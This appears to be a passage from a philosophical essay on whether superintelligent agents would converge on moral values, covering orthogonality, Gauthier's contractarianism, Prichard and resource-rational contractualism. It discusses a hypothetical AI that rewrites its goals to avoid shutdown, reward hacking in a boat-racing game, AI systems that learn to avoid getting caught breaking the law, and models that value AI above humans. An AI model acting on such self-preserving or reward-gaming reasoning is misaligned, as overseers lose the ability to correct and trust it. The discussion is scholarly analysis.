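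Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, thinks machines would have to be more like Scrooge than Bostrom allows. Computer languages have no term for happiness, and even "make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't settle whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips so flimsy that they would snap in use. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so a superintelligence with a complex goal would have to work out for itself what that goal was. Petersen thinks this kind of reasoning brings in ethical considerations.

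He raises an obvious difficulty, which he calls Hume's dilemma. If an agent changes a final goal for a reason, it must be judging that goal by some other standard, and then the other standard was its final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen's answer is that an agent can judge its goals by how well they fit with each other and with its beliefs. Coherence is too formal to be a goal in its own right, but it does rule some things out, such as a goal that both requires and forbids very small paperclips. (He still treats the dilemma as a problem to be solved in a later paper, *Machines learning values* (2020).)

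How much this helps depends on how the agent fills in the details of its goal. If something counts as a paperclip only when somebody might use it, then a system that turned all people and paper into bent wire would have failed by its own standard. But the system could just as coherently decide that any wire of the right shape counts. And an agent whose goal was simple enough to write down in full, such as calculating ever more digits of pi, might have no details to fill in.

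Petersen also thinks an agent's goals must be coherent over time. He uses Derek Parfit's case of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom replies that the man may be irrational in some sense and still be highly intelligent. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined a similar character, Hortense, who books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on the anaesthetic, knowing that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel. So she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her there. Petersen concludes that her odd goal makes her a bad planner even by Bostrom's standards, since Bostrom expects a good planner to protect its final goals from change.

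This is a good point about Hortense, but a paperclip maximizer wants the same thing every day and has no need of thugs. Petersen believes that coherence, together with certain beliefs that any superintelligence would hold, is enough to produce ethical behaviour. For that, an agent would have to extend to others the cooperation it expects from its own later selves. One might argue that the boundary is vague for software, which could copy itself, swap memories and rewrite its personality. Bostrom suggests, however, that such agents might count as surviving mainly because their goals continue. In that case Ann is no more a later self of the paperclip maximizer than a rock is. (Marcus Arvan's attempt to get from Ann's future selves to Ben ran into similar trouble.)

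The philosopher Totschnig also argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world and of itself may well change its final goal as it develops. He expects it to pursue a goal that makes sense given what it understands. This is easy to believe when the original goal rests on a mistake. For example, a system built to get as many souls as possible into heaven would have a problem if it became convinced that heaven doesn't exist.

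But we can't tell from this what a superintelligence would want next. Totschnig considers several possibilities. If there are objective values, he thinks a superintelligence will discover and adopt them. If our values are products of our evolution, its values will be products of its own and may be very different. If all values are arbitrary, it might pick a goal arbitrarily or do nothing at all. Only the first possibility would give us a reason to expect different superintelligences to converge on moral goals, and it assumes that an agent that discovers the right values will want to act on them.

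### Is morality part of being an agent?

Constitutivists hold that being an agent commits one to certain norms, much as playing chess commits one to trying to checkmate the opponent. Christine Korsgaard defends a Kantian version of this view. She argues, roughly, that an agent that acts for reasons must value its own capacity to choose its ends, and can't consistently deny that the same capacity has value in others. If she is right, and if an intelligent being has to be a coherent agent, then every superintelligence is committed to morality.

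Petersen calls this highly controversial and mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that it seems possible to imagine a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to cause as much suffering as he can. Korsgaard would have to show that this Caligula contradicts himself. The most obvious place for a contradiction is the step from valuing his own choices to valuing other people's, but he can resist that step as the selfish Ann resisted the argument from pain.

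David Enoch's objection doesn't depend on whether a coherent Caligula is possible. Even if Korsgaard is right that all agents are committed to moral norms, someone could still ask why they should care about being an agent. They might be just as happy to be what Enoch calls a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks that commitment. Defenders of constitutivism answer that nobody can opt out of agency, because even asking the question is something one does for a reason. But being unable to leave a game doesn't give one a reason to play it well. A prisoner forced to play chess every day can move the pieces without caring who wins.

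The question of why one should be an agent may be a little artificial for humans, since we can hardly help being agents, but it is less so for a machine. If something must accept moral norms to count as an agent, then a machine that plans brilliantly to make paperclips and ignores those norms isn't an agent, but it will still make paperclips.

### Changing goals to become a better partner

Agents might also come to share goals for practical reasons, as the paperclip and thumbtack systems did when they merged. Bostrom accepts this kind of exception. For example, an agent that loses good deals because nobody trusts it could make itself value keeping its word and let others verify the change.

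Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, use this exception to challenge Bostrom's thesis. They distinguish a weak version, that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in *some* environment, from a strong version, that this holds in *every* environment. They reject only the strong version.

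In their story, a system that wants paperclips learns that its programmers are thinking of turning it off. It can't reassure them with a promise, because it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites itself to care equally about paperclips and about what the programmers want. Suppose it would make 1,000 paperclips if they left it running, but there is only a 10% chance of that unless it changes, so it expects to make 100. If the rewrite ensures they leave it running but halves its output, it expects to make 500, which makes the rewrite worthwhile by its original goal.

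Such changes to an agent's goals make sense only if the agent cares how others will treat it and they can see at least part of what it wants. A more intelligent agent will understand these situations better and will often choose different changes, so its goals depend on its intelligence. An agent that is already far more powerful than everyone else has no need to change its goals, so this argument gives no new reason to expect restraint from it.

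The goals agents would acquire this way are not always attractive. As in the commitment races, an agent may gain by visibly hating to give in or by enjoying revenge. It can also lose by being honest. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if unsure. Suppose the defender loses 2 in a raid and 10 if the castle is destroyed. A defender that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever it is, so if it stays silent, the attacker knows the castle is weak. This defender loses 5 on average. If the defender is a known liar, the attacker can't learn anything from what it says and raids the fields, so the defender loses only 2.

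Miller and colleagues then consider many evenly matched agents that compete so fiercely that any agent slightly behind its neighbours dies. Each agent meets another every day, and the more its goals are devoted to dealing well with others, the more resources it gets. An agent that still partly values paperclips falls behind one that values them slightly less. The survivors might end up with nearly the same goals and almost none of their original ones. The agents could avoid this by agreeing to limit how much they change their goals, but each would be tempted to cheat.

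They stress that the agents might not converge even then. Suppose an aggressive agent gets 10 points when it meets a passive one, which gets 0. Two passive agents get 5 each, and two aggressive ones fight and lose 5 each. An agent then does better by being the opposite of everybody else. With these numbers the population settles at half aggressive and half passive, so equally intelligent agents still want different things.

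Where competing agents do become alike, they come to share whatever goals help them survive. Those goals may include keeping promises to other powerful agents, but competition gives them no reason to extend this to anyone who can neither help nor hurt them. Competition would also weaken one system's original concern for people as readily as another's for paperclips.

An agent can lose its original goal through a series of changes that each looked sensible. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer agree to value both equally. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. Suppose a war with it would leave them 20 of each, while adopting its goals would bring 100 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Under their shared goal, 100 is better than 40, so they adopt its goals, and the former paperclip maximizer now wants to rid the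 universe of paperclips. It could have protected itself by refusing in advance any change that was bad by its first goal, but others would then have trusted it less. An agent that valued kindness could lose that goal in the same way, which is a good reason not to assume that bargaining makes agents more moral.

Competition can have a similar effect on systems that never rewrite themselves. Hendrycks expects companies to copy whichever AI systems do best. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will often do better, and more companies will use it. In time, their systems might become equally unscrupulous.

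### What trained systems can tell us

Dung thinks that current AI research gives some support to the orthogonality thesis. Developers train most leading systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to earn as much as it can of a reward that the developers define. They can train a program to be excellent at earning almost any reward. In one boat-racing game, a program learned that it could score more by circling and hitting the same three targets than by finishing the race, even though it kept crashing into other boats and caught fire. Dung leaves open whether developers could train the much broader abilities of a superintelligence with just any reward. If they couldn't, those abilities would put some limits on its goals.

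There is also some evidence of convergence. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models had more similar preferences. But developers train these models on much of the same text and correct them in similar ways, which could explain the similarity without any discovery of moral truth. Some of the preferences were disturbing, such as valuing AI systems above some humans.

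None of this settles what ideally rational agents would do. The boat program never evaluated whether its score was worth having, so we can't infer from its behaviour what it would have concluded if it had. If language models agree because of their common training, they might stop agreeing once they could examine and change their values.

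## Whether such an agreement amounts to morality

Suppose intelligent agents with all sorts of goals would agree on a cooperative policy and follow it. They would tell the truth, keep promises and help each other, though many of them might still care only about themselves or about making paperclips. Would their agreement amount to morality?

Suppose a selfish Ann comes across a hiker with a broken leg on an empty mountain. She could take his money and leave, and nobody would ever know. She calls for help instead, because people who follow a policy of helping do better, on average, across all the positions they might have been in. If she had robbed him, her mistake would have been departing from the policy with the best prospects for herself, the same kind of mistake as saving too little for retirement. The hiker's pain matters to her reasoning only because he would have bargained to avoid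 it.

### The wrong kind of reason

H. A. Prichard gave the classic statement of this objection in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912). People who notice how often duty conflicts with their interests start to wonder why they should do it. Many philosophers since Plato have answered that doing our duty will make us happier. Prichard compares this to telling someone that a medicine will cure her, because both make an unwilling person willing. But someone who wonders whether she ought to keep her promises when doing so is against her interests wants to know whether she really has that duty, and an appeal to advantage "only makes us want to keep them".

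In *Duty and Interest*, a later paper reprinted in *Moral Writings*, Prichard (2002) adds that anyone who ties duty to interest in this way has to say that our only duty is to do what benefits us.

Prichard thinks duties need no proof. In his view, once Ann knows that the hiker is hurt and that she can help, she can see directly that she ought to help, just as she can see that a three-sided figure must have three angles. According to *Prichard on Moral Obligation* (2010), he holds that the only possible answer to "Why ought I to do what I morally ought to do?" is "Because you morally ought to."

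If this is right, no argument about policies could ground morality in the sense of making moral claims true. But Prichard thinks an "ought" can come only from another "ought", so he also rejects arguments that appeal to other people's good, such as the utilitarian argument that we ought to make people happy because happiness is good. And if Ann looks at the hiker and sees no duty, Prichard can do little except tell her to look again.

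He also distinguishes an act's motive from its rightness, which helps the other side. If we pay our bills only because we are afraid of the county court, he says, we have still done what we ought to do. So Ann's selfish motive doesn't make it wrong for her to call for help. The objection has to be about what *makes* the call right. Most people would say the hiker's broken leg does, while under the theory Ann's prospects do.

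Suppose a machine that feels nothing has valuable things to trade and wants nobody to paint a certain rock blue, even if it would never find out. If Ann gains enough by being the sort of agent the machine will trade with, she has the same kind of reason to leave the rock alone as she has to help the hiker. That seems wrong, because painting the rock would harm no one.

### What a contractarian can reply

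As a contractarian, Gauthier derives morality from an agreement between people who look after their own interests. He can answer that his critics want something impossible, which is a reason that applies to every rational agent, whatever it cares about, and is also about the hiker. If all reasons depend on what an agent cares about, as Gauthier believes, then a paperclip maximizer's reason to help the hiker must ultimately be about paperclips.

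On that view of reasons, the main alternative is that morality consists in caring about other people, but then it gives no reason to anyone who doesn't care. Gauthier can accept that a person who cares about the hiker should help him for the hiker's sake, but his argument is meant for people who don't care.

This reply seems strong against critics who share his view of reasons, but it won't persuade a moral realist, who thinks the hiker's pain gives Ann a reason to help whether she cares or not.

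Gauthier also expects people who gain from cooperating to become fond of each other. Musicians may join an orchestra for the pay and end up caring how the others are doing. Giving other people's interests some weight may even be easier than continually working out how respecting them serves one's own. This account is believable for humans, but it relies on human psychology. A paperclip maximizer could cooperate for years without coming to care about its partners.

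Without such feelings, Ann would look for ways to have fewer duties. One way would be to become a better liar, since under Gauthier's argument, the best liars have no reason to be honest.

### Agreements nobody made

If Ann gave Ben her word, most people would agree that she has some reason to keep it. Gauthier asks her to keep agreements that she only *would have* made. But she would have made all sorts of agreements in the right circumstances. If someone had offered her a million dollars to become a person who jumps in the river whenever it rains, she might have accepted. Nobody made that offer, so she has no reason to jump in. Gauthier needs to explain why his imaginary bargain should bind her when this one doesn't.

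In 2013 Gauthier answered that people can't actually hold the bargaining session, but that following the principles they would have chosen there brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. A selfish agent may not care about this ideal, attractive as it is, and Gauthier set out to give reasons to that agent too. The argument about a choice before birth has the same difficulty, and its bargaining session is even stranger.

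Another worry is that the scheme rewards threats. Suppose Ann would get 10 units of utility on her own and Ben 6, and they could get 18 by working together. If they share the 2 extra units equally, she gets 11 and he gets 7. But Ann is stronger, and she could start by beating Ben until he works for her. She would then get 12 and he would get 1, a total of only 13 because she spends some of her time guarding him. If she then offers to stop in return for his willing work, they have 5 units to gain. Sharing those equally gives her 14.5 and him 3.5. Both are better off than they were during the beatings, and Ann has 3.5 more than if she had never hit him.

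The condition Gauthier takes from Locke forbids this, because Ann gained by making Ben worse off. Gauthier expects rational agents not to threaten each other, partly because carrying out a threat would leave them worse off. But his agents can bind themselves to do things that leave them worse off, and Ann doesn't even need to bind herself, since she gains by beating Ben anyway. His better reason is that threats waste resources on both sides, so agents might agree in advance not to make them. People who didn't know who was stronger would probably sign that agreement, but Ann knows she is stronger and so has less reason to.

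Ben could bind himself to refuse any deal that takes the beatings as its baseline, but Ann could bind herself to refuse any deal that doesn't, which would put them in a commitment race.

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism avoids much of this by giving the parties a different motive. His formula, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is roughly that an act is wrong if any principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Ben can reasonably reject a principle that lets Ann beat him into a worse bargain. This also comes closer to the right kind of reason, because Ann has to be able to justify her conduct to Ben. But she has to care about justifying herself to him, or at least have a reason to, and Scanlon doesn't try to derive that from her self-interest.

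### Whom the agreement protects

Three cases test how much of ordinary morality such agreements could cover: a caged hen, an infant too severely disabled ever to make an agreement, and the people of a small island that a far stronger nation could seize. In the table, a bargain among equals is one in which every party can refuse and nobody can use their strength to get better terms.

| | Bargain among equals | Bargain weighted by power | Choice before birth |
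| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hen | Only if a party cares about hens | Only if a powerful party cares about hens | If the chooser might be a hen and gives that enough weight |
| Disabled infant | Only if a party cares about the infant | Only if a powerful party cares about the infant | If the chooser might be the infant and care doesn't cost too much |
| Islanders | Yes | Only if they have enough to offer | Yes, unless the other side gains enough |

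A hen can't make or keep an agreement, so it is not a party to either bargain, and making the parties equal doesn't help it. A trustee could bargain for it, but someone would first have to decide that hens should have trustees and rocks should not, and the obvious reason to treat them differently is that hens can suffer.

Before birth, the answer depends on how likely the chooser thinks she is to be born a hen, as in the earlier example of the cages.

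The infant is in the same position as the hen in both bargains. Its parents will probably insist on protecting it and may be able to offer something in return, but an orphan whom nobody loves has no such help. Most people would say that the orphan has just as strong a claim to protection, and neither bargain can explain why.

The choice before birth does much better here. Suppose one child in a thousand is born with the disability, and care would improve that child's life by 50 units. A chooser who is equally likely to be any of the thousand accepts a duty of care as long as it takes less than about 0.05 units from each of the other 999. If the infant is the worst-off person, a chooser who follows maximin would accept a much larger loss to the others. Ann can also imagine herself in this position more easily than in the hen's. She could have suffered an injury at birth and still been Ann,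 even if Kripke is right that she couldn't have had different parents.

The islanders can make agreements, so a bargain among equals protects them. They would simply refuse to let anyone take their island. Their trouble is that the strong nation has no need to bargain as an equal. Suppose it would gain 30 units by seizing the island and 20 by trading with the islanders, who would lose 500 if it invaded. In a bargain weighted by power, they have to offer it at least another 10 to be left alone. If they have nothing more to offer, it invades. Their loss of 500 affects the result only by making them willing to pay. Gauthier's rule against worsening other people's position doesn't save them either, because it applies only between people who mean to cooperate. (Soares thinks humans facing a powerful AI system would have nothing to offer it.)

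A chooser who might turn out to be anyone would forbid the invasion, because the islanders would lose 500 units, far more than the nation would gain. But if the nation had enough citizens to gain 1,000 units in total, a chooser who goes by average welfare would allow it. In that case the islanders would be safer in a bargain among equals, where they can say no, than under a rule that adds up everyone's welfare.

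The answers differ because a bargain among equals protects those who can agree to something, a bargain weighted by power protects those who can also offer something in return, and a choice before birth protects those whom the chooser might have been. None of these groups is the same as the group of beings who can suffer. A choice before birth can protect that whole group if the chooser might have been any of its members. But someone who sets up the choice that way has probably already decided that suffering matters, much as Rawls's veil reflects a belief in fairness that people already hold.

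### Care, cooperation and deference

The question may be difficult partly because people use the word "morality" for at least three attitudes. One is care, which means wanting someone's life to go well. Another is cooperation, which means respecting other people's ability to pursue their own goals, and includes honesty, fairness and keeping one's word. A third is deference, as when a soldier follows a good commander's orders.

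Care makes most sense towards those who are much less capable, such as infants, animals and people who will live in the future. They would be hard to negotiate with, and we may even decide what some of them will want. Cooperation makes most sense between people of roughly equal ability, and deference towards someone who is both more capable and trustworthy.

Care without cooperation can lead to conflict between equals. If Ann cares about Ben's health and locks up his cigarettes, they will probably quarrel, even if she is right that smoking harms him. And cooperation gives little help in deciding how to treat future people. Someone who wanted only to help them reach their goals could arrange for them to have goals that are very easy to satisfy.

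The argument from self-interest is best at producing cooperation, as in the examples of Gauthier's farmers and the programs that read each other. It can also produce deference. If Ann trusts her doctor completely, following his advice serves her own goals. But when someone is much cleverer than she is, she may not be able to tell whether he deserves that trust, and he may be good at faking trustworthiness.

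Care is much harder to get from the argument. Ann could care about the hiker because she is that kind of person, but she doesn't acquire that feeling by working out which policy has the best prospects. The argument could at most get her to behave *as if* she cared, and for people who can do nothing for her, even that works only if she chooses before birth. To make that choice, she has to set aside what she knows about her own strength, and perhaps her own values too, which would leave her little to base a commitment on.

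An agreement between self-interested agents might account for a good deal of what people call justice, but much less of what they call kindness. Someone could reasonably accept this and say that the rest of morality comes from elsewhere, but they would be giving up on deriving all of morality from rational self-interest.

### Do people already think this way?

A defender of the argument could say that human morality has always been a kind of agreement. Levine, Chater and colleagues propose a similar theory of psychology in *Resource-rational contractualism*. They think much of our moral thinking aims at what people would agree to if they could all sit down and bargain. Since that would take far too long, we use shortcuts that are "resource-rational", meaning they make the best use of limited time and thought.

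Some shortcuts replace the discussion. Instead of asking a neighbour whether we may borrow her ladder, we imagine what she would say, or remember what she said last time. Others replace case-by-case decisions with a standard we can reuse, such as a rule about actions ("wait your turn") or a rough idea of how much weight to give different people's welfare. Levine and colleagues therefore think that moral rules and calculations of welfare are often ways of approximating an agreement.

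Levine and colleagues point out that bargainers wouldn't agree to maximize total welfare. Suppose two people have ten tokens to divide, and a token is worth $1 to one of them and $2 to the other. The total is highest, at $20, if the second person gets them all, but the first would never accept that. The Nash solution gives them five each. That totals only $15, but Levine and colleagues think most people would find this division fairer. They also cite experiments in which people who divided resources together came close to the Nash solution and considered the result fair.

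The theory also explains exceptions well. In a coffee shop, people will usually let a customer who got the wrong drink go back to the front of the line, but not one who says he is in a hurry. Both would save the same amount of time, but the first has already waited his turn, and people understand that the line exists to share out the waiting.

Levine and colleagues accept that the theory has limits. A worker with no better option may agree to terrible pay and conditions. Both sides are better off than they would be without the deal, and the Nash solution favours the employer, yet many people think the employer does something wrong. The duty to look after one's children probably comes from evolution without any bargaining, since infants have so little bargaining power.

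*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the theory with 27 commentaries. In one of them, *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe asked people about two outcomes that rational bargainers would reach. More than 80% of participants judged one outcome immoral, and "immoral" was also the most common answer for the other. This shows that people can recognize a bargain as rational and still condemn it, though two cases can't show how often this happens.

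Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, think the theory conflates two traditions, Gauthier's bargaining for advantage and Scanlon's search for principles that people can justify to each other. They argue that we need standards of fairness beyond self-interest to explain how people judge dealings between the strong and the weak. The islanders' case supports their argument. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, adds that the theory can't easily explain what ordinary people think about animals and future generations.

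Stanford and Poulin, in *The difference between street parking and slavery*, make an objection closer to Prichard's. People experience moral duties as imposed from outside and feel they are not free to change them, whereas the parties to a bargain can always renegotiate. If a town's drivers all agreed to park on the other side of the street, that side would become the right one, but few people think slavery would become right if everyone agreed to it. In their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), Levine and colleagues say the commentaries helped clarify the theory's limitations, and they use the commentaries to revise it.

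Even if it covers only part of moral thinking, the theory weakens the charge that contractarians are describing something other than morality, because ordinary moral thinkers ask all the time what others would have agreed to. It is less clear how much of moral judgment agreement explains, because treating rules as shortcuts for maximizing everyone's welfare could explain some of the same judgments.

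The theory isn't meant to show that people *ought* to think this way, and it would be a mistake to use it for that. Slave owners might agree among themselves never to help each other's slaves escape, and come to regard this as a duty. Even if a psychologist could fully explain that belief as the product of a bargain, the belief would still be false. Knowing how people reason about agreements also doesn't give a selfish person a reason to keep one.

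The theory may even give us reason to doubt that more intelligent agents would be more moral. Levine and colleagues suggest that people sometimes extend concern to others who have nothing to bargain with because they apply a familiar rule too widely. A shopkeeper, for example, is as polite to a tourist he will never see again as to his regular customers, because it is easier to treat everyone alike. A much more intelligent agent would have less need for such shortcuts, since it could work out how polite it needed to be to each customer. If some of our concern for the powerless comes from these shortcuts, such an agent might have less of it.
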